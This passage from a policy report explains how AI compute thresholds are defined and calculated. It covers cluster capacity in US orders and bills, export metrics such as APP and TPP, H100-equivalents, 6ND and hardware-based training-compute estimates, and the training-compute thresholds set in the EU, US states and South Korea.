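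An operator with 60,000 H100s would therefore be well below the threshold at dense 16-bit speed and above it at dense 8-bit speed. The phrase "theoretical maximum" supports using the highest figure, but "for training AI" suggests leaving out speeds that developers can't use in training. The range is wider for newer chips. Nvidia's B200 has a dense peak of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and 9 × 10¹⁵ on 4-bit numbers, so the threshold could be about 44,000 chips or about 11,000.

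### Changes by the Commerce Department and California

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal removed the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, raised the network speed threshold to more than 300 Gbit/s and changed the capacity threshold to "greater than" 10²⁰ operations per second, "without sparsity". A note added that a multiplication followed by an addition, which AI chips perform in one step, counts as two operations. Without that note, an operator could have counted the step as one operation and reported half the capacity.

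These changes made the calculation clearer, but the Bureau still didn't specify a precision, so an operator using H100s could have put the threshold at either 50,500 or 101,000 chips. The higher network speed would have exempted clusters with 200 Gbit/s links, but the Bureau didn't say whether it meant the speed of a link or of a whole server's connection. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

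California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models, borrowed the order's definition without its site condition. The text introduced in February, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required networking of "over 100 gigabits", which is an amount of data, not a speed. The March version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), added "per second" and changed the capacity to "at least" 10²⁰. It also covered any cluster that "can be used for" training AI, so an operator could not avoid being covered by using its machines for something else. The later text in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* has the same wording.

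Without a requirement that the machines be at one site, a cloud company's machines in different cities might have counted as one cluster if fast links connected them. The company could have disputed this, because "data center networking" usually means the network inside a data centre. The classification would have mattered because the March version of the bill would have required cluster operators to verify the identity of customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, keep records for seven years and publish their prices. The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

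The White House's July 2025 order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* measures data centres by electricity. It defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that requires more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI inference, training, simulation or synthetic data generation. If each H100 needs 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, 100 megawatts would power about 77,000 of them. Their combined performance would be below the 2023 threshold at dense 16-bit precision and above it at 8-bit.

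An electricity measure does not depend on numerical precision, but the computing power behind each megawatt rises as chips become more efficient. The measure also depends on how a developer divides its construction, since only new load counts. A company that added 60 megawatts to an 80-megawatt site would not qualify. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), lists loans, grants and tax incentives for qualifying projects, so companies have a reason to report a large number, whereas under the 2023 order they had a reason to report a small one.

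### Measuring supercomputers for export

Governments had faced most of these questions before, when they restricted exports of supercomputers. From 1991 to 2006 the United States used a measure called composite theoretical performance (CTP), expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters multiplied each processing unit's maximum calculation rate by ⅓ + (word length ÷ 96), where word length is the number of bits in each number. A 64-bit operation counted fully and a 16-bit operation counted half. Exporters then added the results for all the units, with discounts that depended on how the units shared memory and exchanged data.

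As processors became more complicated, CTP became difficult to calculate and sometimes required confidential design details. Even experts disagreed about the correct value, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). CTP also ranked computers badly. Cheap processors had gained many short-number operations for multimedia, and counting these could overstate a machine's scientific performance by up to a factor of two, according to the bureau's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). CTP arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers and were often the machines that mattered most for national security.

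The United States and Japan proposed a replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP). The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on exports with military uses, accepted it in December 2005. The formula is APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ, where R is each processor's peak rate of 64-bit additions and multiplications, and W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The unit is the weighted teraFLOPS (WT), and the new control level for computers was 0.75 WT. The weights came from the share of peak speed that each kind of machine achieved in practice, so the formula roughly allows for utilisation. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the 0.3 "a rough approximation".

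APP treated networks very differently from the 2023 order. Under the guide, exporters did not add up the ratings of servers joined by Ethernet, InfiniBand or other standard networks. In the guide's example, an AMD Opteron processor at 2.6 GHz performs two operations per cycle, or 0.0052 teraFLOPS, which gives 0.00156 WT after weighting. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 1,024 of these processors on Cray's own network rates 1.6 WT, more than twice the control level. The same 1,024 processors in 256 ordinary servers connected by Ethernet would rate 0.00624 WT, the same as one server. Under the same rule, a modern cluster of 100,000 GPUs on Ethernet would also have the rating of a single server.

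The exemption reflected what governments could control. Anyone could buy ordinary servers and connect them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that Chinese clusters of this kind were already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. Export officials wanted to single out special machines that few companies could build, whereas the 2023 order was meant to find anyone able to train a large model, and standard equipment works well for that.

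The guide required a rating that was easy to complete, did not depend on software, was open to government audit and gave each computer a single number. Exporters could usually calculate APP from published literature, without tests. Reconfigurable chips were an exception, because their speed depends on how someone programs them. If a manufacturer claimed in a brochure that a processor could perform operations simultaneously, the exporter had to assume that it could. For a computer with several operating modes, the exporter used the one with the highest rating. Spare processors did not count. Extra speed that a customer could pay to unlock did not count until the manufacturer unlocked it. The 2023 order had no comparable rules.

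Since 1999, people had suggested alternatives to composite theoretical performance (CTP), such as counting processors or including the bandwidth of memory and of the links between processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that every alternative raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data than CTP.

When the measure changed from CTP to APP, no general formula could convert the old thresholds. For controls without a Wassenaar equivalent, officials found a chip whose CTP roughly matched the old threshold, calculated its APP and rounded up. For example, a threshold of 6 million theoretical operations per second was close to the CTP of an Intel 386, so it became 0.00001 WT. A different chip with the same CTP could have produced a different threshold.

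Officials also had to keep the numbers consistent within one set of regulations. The main control level for computers was 260 million operations per second until 1998. Officials then raised it several times but repeatedly overlooked a related figure of 500 million in another section. Updates could also be slow. The Wassenaar states agreed to raise the APP level in December 2009, but the President's report to Congress did not follow until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

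### Total processing performance

The reasons for ignoring short numbers in 2006 do not apply to AI. An H100 performs about 15 times as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers as on 64-bit numbers, and developers train mostly with the shorter ones. A chip without 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, even if it trains language models well.

When the United States restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022, the Bureau therefore used a new measure. It multiplied a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation, and set the limit at 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992. The restrictions covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon sold versions for China with slower connections and almost the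 same calculating speed. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the connection test, a measure that officials had avoided in 2006.

The 2023 rule named the remaining measure total processing performance (TPP). The formula is TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and the 2 counts each step as two operations. An exporter calculates TPP for every precision the chip supports, using dense speeds only, and takes the highest result. An H100 scores about 15,800 at either 16-bit or 8-bit, because halving the bit length doubles the speed. The formula therefore largely removes the ambiguity about precision in the cluster definition. It also assumes, by convention, that an 8-bit operation is worth exactly half a 16-bit one. How well this assumption fits depends on how much accuracy a developer loses with shorter numbers.

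A limit on TPP alone would have let buyers replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. The Bureau therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern transistor designs. The strictest category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of 4,700 would need about 794 square millimetres of silicon to stay out of this category, nearly the size of an A100. Manufacturers could lower the density by making chips larger, but larger chips cost more to produce.

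TPP is easy to check because manufacturers advertise peak speeds and customers can test them. Performance density is harder, because datasheets often omit the silicon area and someone may have to open the chip to measure it. Neither figure shows what happens after a sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the controls rely on officials being able to detect chips diverted through third countries or slower chips combined into larger systems, but provide no means of doing so.

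In January 2026 the Bureau relaxed its policy and agreed to consider licences to sell some faster chips to China case by case. These chips had to have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X met both limits, but the B200 did not. Datasheets now routinely list memory bandwidth, another measure that the Bureau chose not to use in 2006. An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips, and a company's shipments of a product to China could not exceed half the number it had supplied to American customers. The limit on quantity has to be checked against sales records rather than a datasheet.

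### H100-equivalents

Chip types change quickly, so analysts often describe a mixed stock of chips as a number of H100-equivalents. Some proposed treaties would also set hardware limits in this unit. The usual method divides a chip's peak speed by that of an H100 at the same precision. An A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100, so 10,000 A100s are about 3,200 H100-equivalents.

The conversion assumes that a chip's peak speed determines how useful it is. This is reasonable for most large training runs, where chips spend much of their time calculating. But when a trained model generates an answer, the chip must read the model's parameters from memory for each new token and often waits for data, so memory bandwidth is a better guide. The figures below come from the manufacturers' published specifications.

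| Chip | TPP | H100-equivalents by dense 16-bit speed | H100-equivalents by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 0.32 | 0.6 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 1 | 1.4 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

The H20, which Nvidia designed for China under the 2023 limits, shows the largest difference. A company with 10,000 of them has about 1,500 H100-equivalents by computing speed and nearly 12,000 by memory bandwidth. Restricting the chip by TPP would therefore have limited Chinese companies' training much more than their ability to run trained models.

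The conversion also depends on numerical precision. If a developer trains with 8-bit floating-point numbers on H100s, an A100 is worth 0.16 of an H100, because it lacks that format and has to use 16-bit numbers. A B200 running a model in 4-bit numbers is worth about 4.5 H100s using 8-bit, twice its value when both use 16-bit. For scientific simulations in 64-bit numbers, the kind of work officials designed APP for, a B200 is slower than an H100.

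## How is a model's training compute calculated?

One method of calculating a model's training compute starts from the chips used to train it, and the other starts from the size of the model and its training data. Both are simple multiplication. For a well-documented language model, the two results are usually within a factor of two of each other, but for one of the European Commission's examples they seem to differ by a factor of ten.

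### Calculating from the chips

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the hardware-based method as

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP/s and U is the average utilisation. The 30-day run on 1,000 chips was a calculation of this kind. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. If the cluster mixes chip types, H is a weighted average. For example, 600 H100s and 400 A100s have an average peak of about 718 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers.

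Outsiders can use the same formula with less information. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, gives an example in its methods page *Estimation*. OpenAI said that training ImageGPT, an image model it described in 2020, took roughly 2,500 days of V100 chip time. Epoch AI assumed that training used 16-bit numbers, for which a V100 has a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, and that utilisation was 30%, which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 50% utilisation, the estimate would have been 1.35 × 10²² FLOP.

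Utilisation is usually the least reliable of the four numbers. Epoch AI puts it at around 30–50% for large training runs, while Erben and colleagues give a range of 20–60%. The term is also ambiguous, because Nvidia's monitoring software uses "GPU utilisation" for the share of time in which a chip was running any program at all. This figure can be close to 100% while the chip performs only 40% of the operations it could. The Commission's formula requires the share of peak speed, but its guidelines specify the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" without defining it. A developer who took the number from the monitoring software could therefore report two and a half times the actual compute.

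Engineers usually measure the share of peak speed that a cluster achieves as "model FLOP utilisation". They count the tokens that the cluster processes each second, multiply by the number of operations that each token should need given the model's size, and divide by the cluster's peak speed. The hardware-based method is therefore partly circular, because multiplying this utilisation by the cluster's peak speed and running time mostly gives back the estimate based on the model. An independent figure would require a count of operations from the chips themselves.

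### Calculating from the model

For most language models, the other method is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in training. Many researchers write it as 6ND.

The factor of 6 is the number of operations each parameter requires per training token. In the forward pass, the model processes a token to predict the next one, and each layer multiplies its input values by its parameters and adds up the results. Each parameter therefore requires one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP.

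The training program then compares the prediction with the real next token and works back through the layers, which is called the backward pass. At each layer, it calculates how the error would change if each parameter changed, and uses the result to adjust that parameter. It also calculates how the error would change if the layer's input changed, and uses the result to work out the adjustments for the layer before. Each of these calculations takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP per parameter and the whole cycle takes 6.

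For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters. It needs 2 million FLOP per token in the forward pass and 4 million in the backward pass. Updating the parameters adds very little compute, because it happens only once per batch, and a batch in Llama 3's pre-training contained up to 16 million tokens.

A token counts towards D every time the model processes it. The Commission's guidelines give the example of "Model G", which has 2.6 billion parameters and whose developer ran 61 billion tokens through it 164 times. D is therefore about 10 trillion, and the training compute is about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Using the size of the dataset as D would give 9.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

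A developer can also add up the operations layer by layer, which should be more accurate but leaves more room for mistakes. Epoch AI's worked example gives 6.97 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the model from *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The example represents each token with 1,024 values but gives the attention layers an input of 64. Using 1,024 there raises the total by about a third, to 9.3 × 10¹⁸. The simple formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ for the same model (213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens), so it would have been a useful check.

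### When six is the wrong number

The formula assumes that every token uses every parameter. But much of a mixture-of-experts model consists of sections called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. For these models, P should be the number of active parameters, meaning those that a typical token uses.

Whether the formula counts all of a model's parameters or only the active ones can determine whether the model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with active parameters and 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP with all of them. The Commission's definition of the formula uses the total number of parameters, but the Commission offers the formula only for "some dense" models, in which every token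 uses every parameter. For other models, its general rule is to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which gives the lower figure for DeepSeek-V3.

Developers sometimes freeze part of a model and train the rest, for instance when they add the ability to read images to a finished language model. Training does not calculate adjustments for frozen parameters, so Erben and colleagues count 4 FLOP per token for each of them instead of 6. Suppose a model has 9 billion frozen parameters and 1 billion trainable ones, and the developer trains it on a trillion tokens. The total is 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, compared with 6 × 10²² if nothing is frozen. If all the frozen layers come before the trainable ones, the backward pass does not reach them, so each frozen parameter requires only 2 FLOP per token and the total falls to 2.4 × 10²² FLOP.

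The annex to their study gives the formula for frozen parameters as (2 × active parameters + 4 × total parameters) × D. This is correct if "active" means trainable, but elsewhere in the study it means the parameters used for each token. Applying that meaning to DeepSeek-V3 gives 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twelve times the correct figure.

The formula underestimates the compute needed for long texts. In a transformer's attention layers, each token takes in information from the tokens before it, and the formula leaves out this work, which grows with the length of the text while the number of parameters stays the same. A typical layer has about 12 × d² parameters, where d is the model's width (the number of values that represent each token), and they require 24 × d² FLOP per token in the forward pass. In a text of L tokens, each token takes in information from L/2 others on average, which requires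 about 4 × d FLOP for each, or 2 × L × d in total. Attention therefore increases the compute by a fraction of L ÷ (12 × d).

For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has a width of 16,384, attention adds about 4% to training compute when texts are 8,192 tokens long and about 67% when they are 131,072 tokens long.

The Commission seems to have made a mistake in its test for when this extra work is negligible. A footnote in the guidelines says that the number of parameters should be much larger than one twelfth of the number of input tokens, but the calculation above shows that the test should use the model's width instead of its number of parameters. For an input of 131,072 tokens, one twelfth is about 11,000. Any language model has far more parameters than that, so every model passes the test as written. Llama 3.1 405B's width is only about one and a half times 11,000, so it would fail a test based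 on width for inputs of that length.

The formula also becomes doubtful when a model uses extremely short numbers. BitNet, an experimental design, restricts parameters to so few values that additions can replace most multiplications. Erben and colleagues suggest that the formula's factor of 6 could fall to 0.16. They get this by dividing 6 by about 38, the factor by which BitNet reduces the energy for each multiplication and addition. But FLOP thresholds are based on operations, not energy, and an addition is still one operation however little energy it uses. If the forward pass needed one addition per parameter instead of a multiplication and an addition, and nothing else changed, the factor would fall only to 5. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP under the ordinary formula would count as 8.3 × 10²⁴ with a factor of 5 and 2.7 × 10²³ with a factor of 0.16.

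Most published calculations count only pre-training tokens in D. Leaving out later training made little difference when the EU drafted the AI Act, because pre-training then took 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Reinforcement learning needs its own calculation. The model first generates answers, which takes 2 FLOP per active parameter per token because there is no backward pass. It then trains on some or all of those answers, which takes 6 FLOP per active parameter per token.

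### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Most of the training texts were about 8,000 tokens long, but around 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens. Erben and colleagues account for these lengths in a more detailed calculation and get 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They consider the difference of about 6% small enough to recommend the simple formula in most cases.

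The hardware-based method gives a much wider range when only the cluster's size is known. Meta used 16,384 H100s, with a combined peak of 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Erben and colleagues say that training runs for the most advanced models usually last two to four months. The total would be 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 20% utilisation for two months, and 1.0 × 10²⁶ at 60% for four months. The estimate from the model's size, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, falls inside this range and would take the cluster about 68 days at 40% utilisation. An outsider could conclude that the model was above the EU threshold, but would need the actual running time and utilisation to be sure that it was below the 10²⁶ used in California and South Korea.

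### The Commission's Model H

In its guidelines, the Commission calculated the training compute of eight models, identified only by letters, to choose a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which a model that generates language would normally count as "general-purpose" under the AI Act. Model H is a language model with about one billion parameters. According to its model card (the developer's published description of the model), training took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. The Commission assumed a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of 50%, which gave 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

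These details match the model card for Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, a small language model from September 2024. The card lists 1.23 billion parameters and 370,000 GPU-hours on the same type of H100. The Commission hasn't confirmed that this is Model H, but it seems unlikely that another model has the same size, chip and number of hours.

According to the card, Meta pre-trained the model on up to 9 trillion tokens. The formula based on parameters and tokens therefore gives at most 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is a tenth of the Commission's figure and below the 10²³ FLOP threshold that the Commission's figure exceeds. The two methods would agree only if utilisation were about 5%. The gap is similar but smaller for the larger model on the same card, which has 3.21 billion parameters.

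| Model | GPU-hours | Hardware-based, at 50% utilisation | 6 × parameters × 9 trillion tokens | Utilisation at which the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 370,000 | 6.6 × 10²³ | 6.6 × 10²² | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 460,000 | 8.2 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²³ | 11% |

The larger model has 2.6 times as many parameters but took only 24% more GPU-hours. If the hours rose linearly with model size, each extra billion parameters would have taken about 45,000 hours, which corresponds to a normal utilisation of about 33%. Each model would also have taken around 314,000 hours regardless of its size. Two models are too few to establish a linear relationship, but the pattern suggests that the chips did a lot of work besides training the small models' own parameters.

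Running larger models is one possible explanation. Meta trained the small models partly by distillation, in which they learned to imitate the outputs of two bigger models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. A forward pass through both bigger models for all 9 trillion tokens would take about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or nearly a million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. That is more than the total GPU-hours Meta reports. The card separately lists 86,000 hours for producing the bigger models' outputs, enough for at most 2 trillion tokens even at the H100's full 16-bit speed. So perhaps Meta used distillation for only part of the data, or also ran the bigger models during the 370,000 hours.

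Pruning could also explain some of the gap. Meta made the small models by removing parts of larger ones, and some of the hours may have gone into training a model before it reached its final size. Later rounds of fine-tuning, which the token count leaves out, may also have used some of the hours. And the chips may have been idle much of the time, because it is hard to keep thousands of them busy with such a small model. The card does not give enough detail to choose between these explanations.

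If distillation accounts for most of the extra hours, 6.6 × 10²² is a fair count of the small model's own training but leaves out other work that improved it. Whether to include that work depends on the counting rule. If the chips were mostly idle, the Commission's figure is ten times too high. Either way, 50% utilisation was a poor guess for this model. Epoch AI generally labels an estimate "Confident", meaning accurate to within a factor of three, when utilisation is its only assumption. That label would have been too optimistic here if the 5% utilisation figure is right.

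The 10²³ threshold does not depend on Model H alone. Model H has the highest training compute of the Commission's eight models and would have the lowest by the other method, but the other seven range from 7.5 × 10²² to 3.7 × 10²³. The choice of method matters more to a company with a model like Model H, because it could decide whether the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to that company.

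### How far apart the two estimates usually are

A gap of this size is probably rare. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates from Epoch AI's database and found an average gap of a factor of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They also cite earlier work that found differences of no more than a factor of two, but their own results suggest that larger gaps occur. If each ratio is the larger estimate divided by the smaller, a standard deviation of 0.68 is possible only if at least one pair differs by more than a factor of 2.5. The sample also includes only models whose developers published enough detail for both calculations, which excludes most of the leading commercial models.

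Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators compare the average with the threshold. However, their study is inconsistent about which average to use. The main text prescribes the geometric mean (the square root of the two estimates' product), while the annex, which contains the model guidance for developers, prescribes the harmonic mean (twice the product divided by the sum).

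If the two estimates are 8 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the model exceeds the EU threshold under the geometric mean (1.02 × 10²⁵) but not under the harmonic mean (9.9 × 10²⁴). The harmonic mean of two different estimates is always lower than their geometric mean. The geometric mean is 1.4% higher when the estimates differ by a typical factor of 1.4, and 74% higher when they differ by a factor of ten.

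The study gives reasons for the geometric mean (it suits ratios and treats both estimates alike) and none for the harmonic mean, so the harmonic mean in the annex is probably the mistake. But the case for averaging at all is not very strong. The study says the geometric mean reduces a difference of a factor of 1.4 to about 1.18, but 1.18 is only the ratio between the average and each estimate. The true figure could still be close to either estimate or outside the range between them. If a developer used the wrong utilisation, averaging would keep part of the error, so it would be better to find out why the estimates differ. The Commission adopted neither mean and lets developers choose any method they judge accurate to within 30%.

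Experts disagree about whether to calculate training compute from the model or from the hardware used to train it. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model when it has enough information, because hardware-based estimates usually involve a guess about utilisation. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, also calls the model-based method more precise and often preferable, though it accepts both. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware-based method for regulation, because it captures work that a formula might miss and does not require a developer to reveal its model's design. However, the hardware-based method cannot separate training from other work on the same chips.

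Counting from the model seems better for a developer calculating its own figure, since the developer knows the design and can apply the right formula to each stage. GPU-hours are most useful for checking that the developer has left nothing out. Such a check would have revealed the problem with Model H, but not its cause.

### Recomputed activations, precision and sparsity

Even with complete records, two developers can get different totals because they treat certain operations differently. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only two sets of openly published guidelines on how to count compute, the first of which was the Frontier Model Forum's. The Commission's guidelines appeared later that year and agree with the Forum's on several points.

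The European Commission says that recomputed activations need not be included in training compute. Activations are the intermediate values that each layer produces during the forward pass, and they are needed again for the backward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete some and recalculate them later. Recomputing all of them adds a second forward pass, which raises the operations the chips perform from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter and token. A hardware counter would then show about 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula. The Frontier Model Forum reasons that the extra operations only save memory and do not make the model more capable. Model FLOP utilisation already excludes them, but a developer using a direct count from its chips has to subtract them to get the same result.

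Both sets of guidelines also count all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, unlike the US formula for total processing performance. The Forum argues that a model's capabilities depend mainly on the number of operations. Erben and colleagues agree, and say that a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. Under this rule, using lower precision lets a developer finish training sooner but does not change the training compute of a model with a given size and amount of data.

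Precision still affects the hardware-based method, because the calculation has to use the chip's peak speed for the number format used in training. DeepSeek says that pre-training its V3 model took about 2.66 million hours on H800 chips, which have the same peak speed as H100s on 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. With the 16-bit peak and 40% utilisation, the result is 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculated from the model's size. But DeepSeek did most of the calculations with 8-bit numbers. With the 8-bit peak and 40% utilisation, the result is 7.6 × 10²⁴, more than twice the estimate from the model's size. The 8-bit peak is the correct one to use, but 40% utilisation is too high, because DeepSeek's chips achieved only about 17% of that peak.

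Outsiders often do not know which number format a developer used. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* reports that it could not determine the format for many high-profile recent models. The format can also be unclear from a developer's own records when a chip trains one model in 16-bit numbers and runs another in 8-bit numbers at the same time. Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the shortest format in such cases, and accept that this may overstate the total.

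The rules for counting sparse computation are less settled. The study for the Commission says to count only operations on non-zero parameters, which fits the treatment of mixture-of-experts models. For chips that skip zeros in hardware, it tells developers to use the corresponding peak speed. A developer might take this to mean the "with sparsity" figure on Nvidia's datasheet, but the dense figure is the right one, and using the sparse figure would double the total at the same utilisation. Neither the Commission's annex on training compute nor the Forum's brief has a rule for this kind of sparsity, though developers have had little need of one so far.

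The two sets of guidelines also allow different amounts of approximation. The Frontier Model Forum accepts shortcuts that change the total by less than 5%, such as leaving out the small network that chooses experts in a mixture-of-experts model. The simple formula misses about 6% of the operations for Llama 3.1 405B, so it narrowly fails this standard but easily meets the Commission's.

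## Which training-compute thresholds have governments set, and which models do they catch?

A 6% error in Llama 3.1 405B's training compute would have no legal consequences. At about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the model is at nearly four times the EU's main threshold and well below the 10²⁶ that California, New York and Illinois use. A company that released the same model today would have the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose AI, but the three states' laws on frontier AI would not cover the model.

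The table shows the thresholds as they stood in December 2026. The South Korean figure comes from the 2025 draft of the decree.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Other tests | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10²³ floating-point operations (indicative) | Model can generate text, speech, images or video | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Applies since August 2025 |
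| EU AI Act, modified models | More than a third of the original model's training compute | None | Modifier takes on a provider's duties | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ floating-point operations | None, but the Commission can designate smaller models | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Applies since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | $500 million in revenue for the stricter tier | Transparency and incident reports; safety framework in the stricter tier | In force since January 2026 |
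| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | $500 million in revenue for the stricter tier | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Stricter tier for large developers | Similar to California, plus yearly independent audits | Signed in July 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ floating-point operations | Further criteria | Risk assessment and reduction, incident monitoring | Act in force since January 2026 |
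| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | None | Reports to the government on training and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |

### The EU's thresholds

The Commission's 10²³ FLOP threshold for general-purpose models is only indicative. A model above it can still fall outside the rules if it does only one kind of task. The Commission's example is a speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. At the chip rental price Heim and Koessler used, 10²³ FLOP costs about $70,000, which many university departments could afford.

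The duties at that level are mostly paperwork. Above 10²⁵, the AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which Erben and colleagues explain as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. Summaries of the law sometimes merge the two levels. Mondaq's article *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* gives 10²⁵ as the EU's threshold for regulating general-purpose models. A developer who relied on it could miss the basic duties for a model trained with a hundredth of that compute.

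A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or roughly $9 million at Heim and Koessler's price. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, at around 1% of the original compute. If the company cannot find out the original training compute, the limit is instead a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. If Meta had kept Llama 3.1 405B's training compute secret, a company modifying it would therefore reach the limit with about a quarter of the compute.

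### The American states

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). These developers must publish transparency reports, report safety incidents and give employees a way to raise concerns. If a developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year, it counts as a "large" developer and must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state an assessment of the risks from using its models internally. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

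Legislators originally set the revenue figure at $100 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The test includes revenue unrelated to AI. A supermarket chain that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would therefore immediately count as a large developer, while a laboratory that spent $2 billion of investors' money and sold nothing would not.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations only if the computing had cost more than $100 million. Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of that size would cost about $70 million, so a developer with cheap chips could have exceeded the compute threshold and still been exempt. The amended Act replaces the cost test with California's revenue test.

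Illinois also followed California's law. Its main addition, according to Mondaq, is a yearly audit of large developers by an independent third party.

Mondaq describes all three state thresholds in floating-point operations, although California's also counts integer operations. The EU's Act mentions only floating-point operations. The difference matters little now because developers train large models almost entirely with floating-point numbers. If a developer moved part of the work to 8-bit integers, that part would count in California but, on a literal reading, not in the EU.

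A developer can also deliberately stay under a fixed threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that critics worry companies will stay just below 10²⁶ operations or arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million. Staying below the compute threshold seems easier, since a developer just over it could train on slightly less data and lose very little performance.

### Why the EU has 10²⁵ and most others 10²⁶

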